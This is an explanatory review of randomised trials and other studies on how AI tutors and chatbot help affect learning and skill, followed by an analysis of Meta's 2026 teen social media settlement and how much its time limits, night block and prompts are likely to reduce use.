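Among big school trials from 2026, one in Sierra Leone had the largest gain. Ghahramani (2026) announced the result for Google DeepMind in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, and *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) gives the details. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 maths classes. Within each school and year group, half of the classes, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini chatbot in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had ordinary maths lessons.

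The chatbot, Gemini, ran in a mode designed to guide pupils rather than give answers. Teachers introduced the topic, put pupils in pairs to work with Gemini, led a discussion and summed up. Pupils spent an average of about 15 hours on these lessons, and 69% reached the 12 hours the researchers had requested. Only 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get answers.

The Gemini classes improved by 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. An outside firm ran the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 pupils at the final test, which means few had dropped out.

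Google described the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. That implies pupils normally gain only 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a year of schooling, so the large number of years partly reflects how slowly pupils in poorer countries usually progress. The margin of error for the gain is also wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD.

For pupils who completed 12 hours, the estimated gain is higher, at 0.38 SD. That is close to the result of dividing 0.26 by 69%, the share of pupils who completed 12 hours, which assumes that the other pupils gained nothing. A pupil who attended 11 hours presumably learned something too, so 0.26 SD is the safer figure.

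Teachers in both groups received the same training, but only the Gemini classes had the tablets or computers and the new lesson format, so the trial cannot show how much pupils would have gained from working in pairs with a good worksheet. It also ended within days of the last lessons, too soon to show what pupils would remember a term later. Stronger pupils gained more. By the report's estimate, a pupil who started one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD, and a pupil who started one SD below would gain about 0.06 SD. A school that bought the tool to help its weakest pupils catch up might see them fall further behind their classmates.

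*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which instructors also led the use of AI. The instructors designed their own tools, such as practice tutors and simulated clients for students to interview, and most made students attempt a problem before receiving an answer. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term, then compared each class's exam results with its results in earlier years.

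Exam scores rose by 0.26 SD when the researchers weighted each class equally and by 0.32 SD when they weighted each student equally. The exams were supervised, and students could not use AI. Li and colleagues had excluded ten sets of class results because students might have used AI in the exams. This rule was sensible, but they had not registered it in advance. They also left out of their main estimate two classes that were supposed to use AI but did not properly introduce it. The result therefore applies to willing instructors who got their tools working, and a university that ordered every department to adopt AI should expect a smaller gain.

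### A tutor that pupils seldom asked

Oreopoulos and Low studied what happens when a school makes a guardrailed AI tutor available and leaves pupils to ask it for help. In 18 Tennessee middle schools, pupils who were behind in maths already attended daily remedial sessions. The researchers randomly chose year groups to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, one click away. The other year groups had their usual mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and, in most schools, practice software without a chatbot.

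Over two years, maths scores in the Khan Academy groups rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD more per school year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the organisation's founder, Sal Khan, prefers to "anchor on" 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full year of participation. That figure assumes that pupils who had left the remedial sessions no longer benefited from them. It is a reasonable estimate for pupils who stay all year, but a district planning for everyone it enrols should use the lower range.

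Neither number measures the effect of the AI tutor. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. The messages were mostly bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or suggested prompts that pupils clicked. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. One pupil wanted to be given the answer because the exercise was already marked wrong.

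Khan Academy appears to work about as well without AI as it does with Khanmigo, its AI tutor. Earlier research on the site without AI estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD for each hour of practice in a year, rising to 0.0086 SD in the most productive classes. Oreopoulos and Low found a gain of 0.0072 SD per hour with Khanmigo. Over 20 hours of practice, that is 0.14 SD with Khanmigo, compared with 0.09 to 0.17 SD without AI. Khanmigo may still have helped some pupils, but practice on the site alone can explain the scores.

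In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo easier to reach by setting it to open automatically, but pupils did not write to it noticeably more. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat the issue is that most students don't treat the software as a good tutor. Younger children may need a person beside them. In *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026), adding human tutors made primary pupils use an AI reading platform more, though Oreopoulos and Low note that the pupils' achievement did not rise.

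Low use is also a reason to be careful with figures from software companies. Barshay (2026) explains in *Same researcher, opposite results* that, as a rule of thumb, only about 5% of pupils use educational software as much as its makers recommend. She describes an Arizona study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor, in which pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less. But the researchers did not assign how much pupils used it, and those who kept practising may have been keener on maths.

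### Lower grades in Maryland

A University of Maryland trial appears to show that an AI tutor does harm. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 students in total, to teach with or without an AI assistant that drew on their course materials. Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the assistant than in sections of the same course without it, and students with the assistant took much less part in online course activities.

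However, only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that so little use could hardly have had such a large effect, and the arithmetic supports him. A later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, estimates a loss of 0.29 SD across all courses. If only the 15% who used the assistant were affected, they would have had to lose an average of 0.29/0.15, or nearly 2 SD, enough to take an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 3rd.

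Other explanations are possible. Students may have taken the official assistant as permission to use ChatGPT for everything, which would lower grades without showing up in the assistant's records. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers could also lower a group's average considerably, and students in the two groups did not all sit the same exam. Instructors who set fewer online activities would also record less participation.

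The trial provides even less evidence about guardrailed tutors, because only two instructors had the assistant set to guide students to an answer at the end of the term. Almost three quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, Palmer (2026) quotes the university's provost, one of the paper's authors, as saying that "we don't have clear findings from the study". The university has put off introducing the assistant more widely.

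### Why the results differ

The table applies the five questions to the main trials.

| Trial | Comparison group | Final test | How students used the AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | Practised without AI | Exam without AI | For help during practice | 17% lower with answers; harm avoided with hints |
| Kestin and Miller, Harvard | Well-taught class | Straight after each lesson | For one whole lesson | Learning roughly doubled |
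| World Bank, Nigeria | No extra sessions | After six weeks | In sessions after school | +0.23 SD in English |
| *Teaching with Gemini*, Sierra Leone | Ordinary lessons | Outside firm's test, within days | About 15 hours, led by teachers | +0.26 SD |
| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | Classes that started a term later | Supervised exams without AI | In ways their instructors designed | +0.26 to 0.32 SD |
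| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Remedial teaching, often with software | District's test each term | When they chose to, which was seldom | +0.06 to 0.08 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | Sections without the assistant | Final course grades | When they chose to; 85% never did | −0.37 SD |

Differences in use explain much of the gap in results between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. Pupils in Sierra Leone used the chatbot as part of the lesson, whereas those in Tennessee had to choose to ask for help. The comparison groups also differed. Sierra Leone has few qualified teachers, particularly in rural areas, while the Tennessee pupils without Khanmigo were already in small remedial groups, so a new tool had less to add.

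Chance may explain some of the rest. The margin of error in Sierra Leone includes gains as small as those in Tennessee, so the two trials don't clearly contradict each other. The Maryland trial and the trial at 19 universities are harder to reconcile, since both involved university courses. The most obvious difference is that most of Li's instructors built tools for their own students and made them try first, while most at Maryland left a central tool on its default setting. Supervised exams are also a better measure of learning than course grades.

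This evidence makes it plausible that AI tutors help when they withhold answers and a teacher builds them into lessons, but no large trial has yet tested these two conditions separately. Researchers could test the teacher's role by giving every class in a school the same answer-withholding tutor, then randomly choosing which teachers build it into lessons and which leave pupils to open it themselves.

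### Inferring an effect without an experiment

Most pupils use AI on their own, outside any trial. Rismanchian and colleagues tried to measure the effect of this use by analysing 3.2 million records of students working on ALEKS, a maths platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill.

They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and answer within seconds, with problems that require her to read a graph and move points on the screen. The second kind is much harder to hand to a chatbot. If students had simply become faster, or the platform easier to use, both kinds should have changed together.

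After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell 27% relative to graph problems over 11 quarters. The relative fall was 31% among high-school pupils and 9% among middle-school pupils. There was no clear change among pupils aged about 10, who have less freedom to use AI.

On a separate college placement test, students who worked at home without supervision also sped up on word problems, but supervised students did not. This is strong evidence that many students were using AI when unsupervised.

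The evidence on learning is more limited. On supervised placement tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students used to get a question right, about 53% now would. The margin of error is wide, from almost no change to a fall to about 46%, because this part of the study had only 6,698 answers. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

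Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could explain why the odds fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. But the two changes could have different causes. Students might use AI to cheat on unsupervised tests and do worse on supervised ones because they read less well than earlier students. Weaker reading would matter more for word problems than for graphs, and PISA reading scores fell sharply over roughly the same period. The comparison for the placement test also begins in mid-2020, during the pandemic.

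The researchers acknowledge that they never observed AI use, and that their data on study time and test results came from different students. Still, the pattern is consistent with the Turkish result holding outside the trial, and short laboratory experiments have also found that people do worse after AI help ends. A school can reasonably conclude that unsupervised homework no longer shows what pupils know, but it can't use the 25% to measure how much AI has harmed their learning.

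### Why pooled studies report very large gains

Meta-analyses of ChatGPT in education have often reported very large average gains, which are hard to reconcile with the trials above. In *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* (2025), Ruiqi Deng and colleagues pooled experimental studies and concluded that ChatGPT improved academic performance. Joshua Weidlich and colleagues objected in *ChatGPT in education* (2025) that such studies often leave unclear what students did with ChatGPT, what the comparison group did, and whether the outcome measured learning.

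Li and colleagues cite both papers when they warn about studies that test students while they can still use AI. Suppose a meta-analysis pools two such studies, each with a gain of 1.2 SD, and a third that gave an unassisted exam and found a gain of 0.1 SD. With equal weights, the average gain is 0.83 SD, although the only study that measured unassisted performance found almost no gain.

Adding studies makes such an average more precise but does not correct it. Li and colleagues also note that many studies last only hours or weeks, cover a single course or do not assign students at random. In a short study, the tool's novelty might make students try harder for a while.

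Some studies also ask students how they feel about their work, which is a poor substitute for a test. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, an instructor let one class use AI for a semester and taught a second class other study strategies. Students with AI felt more efficient and confident but did no better on supervised exams or in their final grades.

The results of less formal reviews also depend on which studies they include. Brookings, a US think tank, reports "substantial learning gains across all studies" in its table of research on AI tutoring. Early trials often tested tools that enthusiastic teachers or developers had carefully set up, whereas the Tennessee pupils got a tutor they could ignore. Before relying on an average from any such review, a head teacher should look for the average for only the randomised studies in which students took the final test without AI.

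## Telling useful AI help from harmful reliance

A pupil can produce better work with a chatbot but learn less than she would have without it. How much she learns depends largely on which part of the work she hands over. A history student loses little practice in history if a chatbot formats her bibliography, but a lot if it constructs her argument. Unlike emotional reliance on a companion chatbot, this kind of reliance doesn't require attachment, and it can develop without compulsive use.

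### Why help can raise performance and lower learning

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing mental work to a tool. People did this long before AI, with shopping lists and calculators. Offloading usually improves performance on the task at hand, but it reduces learning when doing the work would have built the skill.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, summarises older research which found that easy practice can produce good results on the day without producing the best memory later, whereas recalling something unaided feels harder but helps the memory last. A student revising the causes of the First World War might ask a chatbot to list them and find the list clear and familiar. If she had tried to write it herself first, she might have managed only three causes, but the effort would have strengthened her memory of those three and shown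 her what she still had to study.

Mistakes can teach in a similar way. A pupil who adds 2/3 and 1/4 and gets 3/7 learns something when she notices that her answer is smaller than 2/3. If a chatbot gives her the answer, 11/12, she loses the chance to make that mistake and learn from it. But a pupil who has no idea how to begin may learn more from a hint than from another 20 minutes alone.

Help can also make people misjudge their own understanding, because following a good explanation feels much like being able to give one.

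### Fractions with and without a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 US adults. (A different team ran the Maryland trial.) In the first, 354 people worked through fraction problems. One group had a chatbot beside each problem that already had the solution, so they could get it by typing "answer?". After 12 problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three additional problems.

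People who had been given the chatbot solved an average of 57% of these problems, compared with 74% in the control group. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11% in the control group. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping suggests that people gave up.

However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. People with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore probably kept most of its weakest members, while the control group lost them.

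By a rough calculation, if the excluded people would have solved a quarter of the last three problems, including them would lower the control group's average from 74% to about 61% and the AI group's from 57% to 56%. The gap would shrink from 17 percentage points to 5. If they would have solved none, the gap would disappear.

In the second experiment, 667 people first did three easy problems without AI, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a panel of worked examples and removed it before the last three problems, so that both groups lost something from the screen.

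| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded from the AI group | 3% | 12% |
| Excluded from the control group | 26% | 13% |
| Problems solved after AI help | 57% | 71% |
| Problems solved by the control group | 74% | 77% |
| Gap in standard deviations (SD) | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Problems skipped, AI group and control group | 20% and 11% | 10% and 7%, not significant |

The gap fell to 6 points, although the last three problems were the same as before. The AI group's average rose by 14 points, while the control group's rose by 3. One would expect this if the AI group in the first experiment had included more people who couldn't do fractions. The two experiments had different participants, so chance may also have played a role.

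An effect of 0.20 SD is still notable after a session of about 15 minutes, but this better-designed experiment doesn't clearly show that AI help made people give up more.

The third experiment used reading questions like those in the SAT, a US college admissions test. People answered five questions with the chatbot, then three more without it. They solved 76% of those three, compared with 89% for the control group. The difference in skipping was significant in this experiment, at 8% for the chatbot group and 1% for the control group.

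Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, which makes working alone feel harder. They also think that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do. A simpler explanation is that people were annoyed to lose the chatbot and had little incentive to keep trying because their pay didn't depend on their answers. Trattner distinguishes the immediate effect of losing a tool from a loss of skill. These experiments tested people within minutes, so they can't show whether the difference would have lasted until the next day.

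In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These participants solved 65% of the last problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. These two groups had done about equally well on the opening problems. This fits the Turkish trial, in which a tutor that gave hints avoided the harm.

But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who wanted answers from it may have cared less about the task. Such choices can matter a lot. The 12% who said they hadn't used the chatbot solved 89% of the last problems, while the control group, which also worked without AI, solved 77%.

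### Programmers, puzzles and an email from the boss

To study how people learn on the job, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had a chatbot that could write the whole solution. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the other group (0.74 standard deviations). The chatbot group also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

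The gap was largest on debugging (finding errors in code). Developers without the chatbot had run into more errors and had to fix them. They also rated their learning higher, so people in this trial did have some idea of how much they had learned.

Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the sessions. Four developers who had the chatbot write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Four who repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code averaged 24% and were the slowest. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the average effect of AI in this trial is causal, but the contrast between patterns of use is only descriptive. The highest-scoring group, with two people, is also far too small to base a teaching method on.

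Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the number of points deducted for help. They gave 124 adults puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues, and paid them for each correct solution. For 20 minutes in the middle of the study, one group could give up a tenth of a point to reveal the position of one object, a second had to give up almost twice as much, and a third had no help. People asked for help 6.7 times on average with the smaller deduction and 3.3 times with the larger one, though a difference of this size could fairly easily be chance in groups of about 40.

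After the help was removed, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had received none and 87 for those who had paid more. People who had asked for help did worse alone than their performance with the AI suggested. Those who spent a larger share of the time working before they asked improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference. Participants chose how long to wait, so the link between waiting and improvement is only a correlation.

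*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found no harm once people lost the AI. The researchers asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss by working out what had gone wrong at a business such as a café. Access to a chatbot raised scores by 1.24 SD among people with less education and 0.83 SD among those with more. Everyone then answered questions about the case without AI. Among less educated people, those who had had access to the chatbot scored 0.17 SD higher than those who hadn't. More educated people scored about the same either way.

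Participants who got a lot of help wrote equally good replies however long they spent on the task, but those who spent more time scored about 0.67 SD higher on the later questions. Participants also chose how long to spend, so the extra time may not have caused the higher scores.

| Study | What the AI supplied | Pay | Test without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Complete answers | Fixed | New problems | 0.20 SD worse in the corrected fractions experiment, 0.42 SD worse in reading |
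| Shen and Tamkin | Complete code | Fixed | Quiz on the new library | 0.74 SD worse |
| Wu and colleagues | One position at a time, for a fee | Higher for correct answers | New puzzles | Equally accurate, but slower after cheap help |
| Cruces and colleagues | Analysis and a draft reply | Higher for better work | Questions about the same case | No worse, and 0.17 SD better among the less educated |

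The Argentine result is consistent with the others because participants could do well on the later questions by remembering the chatbot's diagnosis. Cruces and colleagues therefore say that gains "carry over" and avoid calling this learning. Testing skill would have required giving participants a new business with a different problem.

In the puzzle study, each request revealed only one of six positions, so participants still had to work out the rest. Pay may also matter, since the clearest harm appeared in the two studies that paid a fixed sum, where people had less reason to study what the AI gave them or to try hard afterwards. Researchers could test this by repeating the fractions experiment and paying half the participants for correct answers on the last three problems.

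All four studies tested people soon after they had used the AI, but schools need to know what happens over years. Trattner cites a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months and estimated that adopting AI raised homework scores and lowered scores on closed-book exams. This longer study is more relevant to schools, but pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who adopted it may have been changing in other ways that affected their scores.

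### Essays, brain activity and "cognitive debt"

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity at the scalp while 54 people wrote essays. A third used ChatGPT, a third a search engine and a third no tools. Over three sessions, the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity at different points on the scalp is linked. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them.

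In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it and still showed reduced brain connectivity on some measures. The researchers call the accumulated effect "cognitive debt".

Much of this has a less alarming explanation. People can't be expected to quote an essay that ChatGPT largely wrote, so their failure to do so doesn't show that their memory has got worse. Using a tool can also reduce the effort a task takes without making someone less able to do it unaided. The fourth session is more relevant to lasting effects, but the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, so they had had less practice than the group that had already done so three times.

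Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comment on*, a critique of the study, that it needed about 159 participants. They also find it unclear how the researchers corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests. At the usual threshold of 5%, 1,000 tests on pure noise would produce about 50 "significant" results. The study's results and discussion sections also contradict each other about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

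Stanković and colleagues add that lower brain connectivity can reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than less thinking. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reports that scientists warn against reading too much into such a small experiment. A school could reasonably conclude that pupils remember little of essays they didn't write, but not that ChatGPT damages their brains.

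### Doctors before and after AI

Losing a skill is different from failing to acquire one, and the best-known evidence on skill loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software to highlight possible growths on the screen.

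The software was active only on some days, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed over the same months could have contributed. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and the records lacked a reason for more than a third of the examinations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), sees several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are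 more likely to become cancer, did not change.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills. A newer trial suggests the opposite. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of detection software.

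Experienced doctors found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 millimetres in 28% of patients before using the software, and in 27% both while using it and afterwards. Less experienced doctors improved from 32% to 40% with the software, then fell to 36% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, that 36% was not clearly higher than the original 32%.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall in the detection rate to about 23%, close to the Polish figure. These doctors also did no better with the software while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The trial counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so it could have missed a decline in detecting smaller ones. Hospitals have good reason to keep measuring how well doctors do without AI, but the evidence so far doesn't establish that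 using AI made doctors worse.

### The calculator objection

Many adults have forgotten how to do long division since they got a calculator, and few of them miss it. Losing some other skills to AI will matter just as little, and people could spend the time on something better. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because a programmer who forgets the exact syntax can easily get it from an AI or a web search.

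The argument fails for skills that later learning depends on, such as the fractions that pupils need for algebra. Chatbots also take over more of the work than calculators do. A pupil using a calculator for a word problem still has to work out what to calculate, but a chatbot can do that step too.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes people using a skill they already have from people still learning one. An accountant who lets software reconcile two accounts saves an hour, but a trainee who does the same may miss the practice that would have taught her how accounts fit together. Even an expert programmer becomes a learner again when she starts using an unfamiliar library.

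People also need skills to check what the AI produces. The debugging result is therefore more worrying than the overall quiz score, since debugging is how a programmer finds out why AI-written code fails. Code can also run perfectly and still solve the wrong problem, and whoever is responsible for the result has to be able to notice. That will remain necessary even though, as supporters of the calculator argument can reply, AI makes fewer mistakes every year and a weak human checker will add little on more and more tasks.

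A skill that people rarely need can still matter in an emergency. Trattner cites research that found airline pilots' navigation and recall of procedures had faded in automated cockpits. Regular practice without the automation can address this decline while keeping the automation's benefits.

A general loss of persistence would be more serious than forgetting long division, because people need persistence to learn almost anything. The evidence for such a loss is still weak, because the difference in skipping was not significant in the larger fractions experiment.

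### How to recognise harmful reliance

Neither a teacher nor a learner can recognise harmful reliance from the number of questions someone asks a chatbot, which did not predict learning in the puzzle study. How the person works before asking, and how well she does without the tool, are more informative. The experiments suggest several warning signs:

- Her work with AI is much better than her work without it, and the unassisted work isn't improving. A short exercise in class every week or two would show this.
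- She asks for the answer before she has tried anything.
- She can't explain her answer, or adapt it when the teacher changes one of the numbers.
- When something goes wrong, she sends the error back to the chatbot without looking for the cause.
- She leaves questions blank that she would have attempted last term.
- She expects to do much better without AI than she actually does. The teacher can check by asking her to predict her mark before an unassisted test.

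A pupil who was already struggling will show some of these signs whether or not she uses AI, so the teacher should compare her current work with her earlier unassisted work. A learner can check her own progress by trying a similar task without AI a few days after finishing one with it. If she manages, she probably learned what she needed, even if the chatbot wrote much of the first version. If she gets stuck at a step the chatbot did for her, she should practise that step before asking for help with it again.

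## Choosing product changes and rules that reduce compulsive use

A learner can decide to do the next exercise without a chatbot. Compulsive use is harder to end that way, so courts and regulators have tried changing the products instead. Meta accepted a long list of changes in its August 2026 settlement with the US states, which a federal judge approved the day the parties announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. EFF (2026), the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, goes through the terms in detail. The main ones for users under 18 are:

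| Change | What it does | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook, not counting videos of 22 minutes or more | On; only a parent can lift it |
| Night block | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., except to messages | On; only a parent can lift it |
| Muted notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and fewer from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days | On |
| Like counts | Hides the number of likes and other reactions | On |
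| Pause prompts | A pause after 60 and 90 minutes in a day, and a notice after every 15 minutes of unbroken use | On |
| Non-personalised feed | Shows posts from friends and followed accounts in order of time | Off until the teenager chooses it |
| Autoplay switch | Stops videos from starting by themselves | Off until the teenager chooses it |

Meta must also check users' ages and pay for an outside audit. Payment dates reported by PPC Land imply that the agreement took effect around 27 August. Meta therefore has until late December 2026 to offer the non-personalised feed and until August 2027 to set up the age checks.

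Infinite scroll is among the features that Meta's teen social media settlement does not address, according to Jennifer King, a Stanford researcher quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

### Time limits on two apps out of five

Lauren Hale and colleagues estimated the effect the new rules could have by applying them to phone records from a large US study of child development. Spangler (2026) reports in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* that Instagram and Facebook made up only 19.7% of the time the teenagers spent on Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat.

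| | Rules on Meta's apps only | Same rules on all five platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers the two-hour limit would affect | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Time it would block on heavy-use days | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Users the midnight block would affect | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| Time it would block on late nights | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Late-night notifications blocked, on average | 9 | 25 |
| School-hours notifications blocked, on average | 14 | 37 |

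Even if every affected teenager reached Meta's limit every day, the average cut across the whole group would be 7.7% of 58 minutes, or about four and a half minutes a day. Hale calls the estimates an "outer limit". They assume that nobody gets round the rules, and the easiest way round is to open another app. Meta concedes in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another".

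Meta's settlement with the states would enter a stricter second phase if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under equivalent rules through a settlement, a law or verified voluntary compliance. The night block would then run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the daily limit would fall to one hour, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* describes the new limit as one hour per app. On that reading, a teenager could still spend two hours a day on Meta's apps, with one hour on Instagram and one on Facebook.

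If the rivals stay out, the two-hour limit lasts five years instead of ten. The second phase can also lapse if a similar new app attracts at least 5 million teenagers for at least 30 minutes a day over four months. TikTok has since settled with Alabama under separate terms. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) considers TikTok's product commitments weaker than Meta's.

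The best experimental support for daily limits comes from the Digital Addiction trial, in which adults who could set their own limits cut their use by 16%. But a teenager who resents her limit has more reason than they did to look for a way around it. She could claim to be an adult, borrow an account or nag a parent to lift the limit.

### The night block and muted notifications

The night block has a clearer purpose, because heavy use may plausibly lead to poor attention and poor results by disrupting sleep. Hale and two colleagues found in a separate study that on nights when young people used their phones more than they usually did, they fell asleep more than an hour later and slept over 20 minutes less. Because the study compared each person with herself, lasting differences between teenagers, such as how strict their parents are, can't explain this result. But trouble sleeping may also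 cause some of the phone use, since someone who can't sleep may pick up her phone.

A night block that prevents ten minutes of use on a late night can add only a little sleep, and a teenager who switches to YouTube may gain none. The case for a block is much stronger if it covers every platform or if parents keep the phone out of the bedroom.

Muting notifications at night addresses a trigger that Meta's own analysis had linked to problematic late-night use. Platformer reports that direct messages and security and safety alerts will still come through during school hours. Friends can therefore reach a pupil about something urgent, but they can also interrupt her lesson to chat. She may check her phone even without notifications, as people did in the trial where turning them off for a week made no clear difference.

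### Prompts that people can dismiss

Since 2023, TikTok has shown teenagers a prompt after 60 minutes of use a day, which they can dismiss by entering a passcode. Internal documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, which NPR reported on in 2024, show that the tool reduced teenagers' average use by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The documents also show that TikTok planned to judge the tool partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust in the company.

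The prompt gave teenagers an easy way to continue when stopping was hardest, so the small fall doesn't show that they were happy with their use. A brief wait in the Danish trial cut teenagers' use by 38%, so some interruptions do work. That wait came before they started scrolling, and they couldn't skip it with a tap.

When Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder was optional, only 0.165% of teenagers, or about one in 600, turned it on, according to a former Meta data scientist's testimony described by Platformer. Meta later turned it on by default for teenagers, but they could still swipe it away (Ortutay, 2026, *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that the reminder had not worked as well as the company had hoped (Michigan Public, *Lights out, Instagram off?*).

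The settlement's notices every 15 minutes may fail for the same reason. Someone who sees up to eight in a two-hour session could soon learn to ignore them. The pauses at 60 and 90 minutes are more likely to work if users must wait, so regulators should ask how long each pause lasts before they count it as a limit.

A limit that actually restricts use can also be too demanding. Only about a quarter of the volunteers in the mobile internet trial kept to the block. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta director who testified for the states, expects some teenagers to feel distressed when the two hours run out, because recommendations will have left them craving more. If many do, their distress would be evidence of compulsive use as well as a problem with the limit.

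### Feeds, autoplay and likes

There is good evidence that a non-personalised feed reduces use, but Meta will leave teenagers to choose it themselves. In the 2020 election study, researchers switched people to a chronological feed, which cut their time on Instagram by about a tenth. If one teenager in 100 chose the feed and used Instagram 10% less, average use among teenagers would fall by 0.1%.

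Turning off autoplay shortened viewing sessions in the Netflix trial, but teenagers on Instagram will have to find the setting themselves. The settlement at least requires Meta to put it within three taps or swipes. Josh Golin, who runs the child safety group Fairplay, told Ortutay he was disappointed that the deal does not require Meta to turn off recommendation algorithms by default.

Hiding like counts may reduce social comparison more than time spent. Meta tested this under the name Project Daisy, and the states alleged that it declined to make the setting the default after estimating a 1% loss of advertising revenue. Meta has long said the results were inconclusive. If the estimate was right, like counts probably increase use only a little. Even when they are hidden, a teenager can still judge how popular her post is by the comments.

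### Age checks and the auditor

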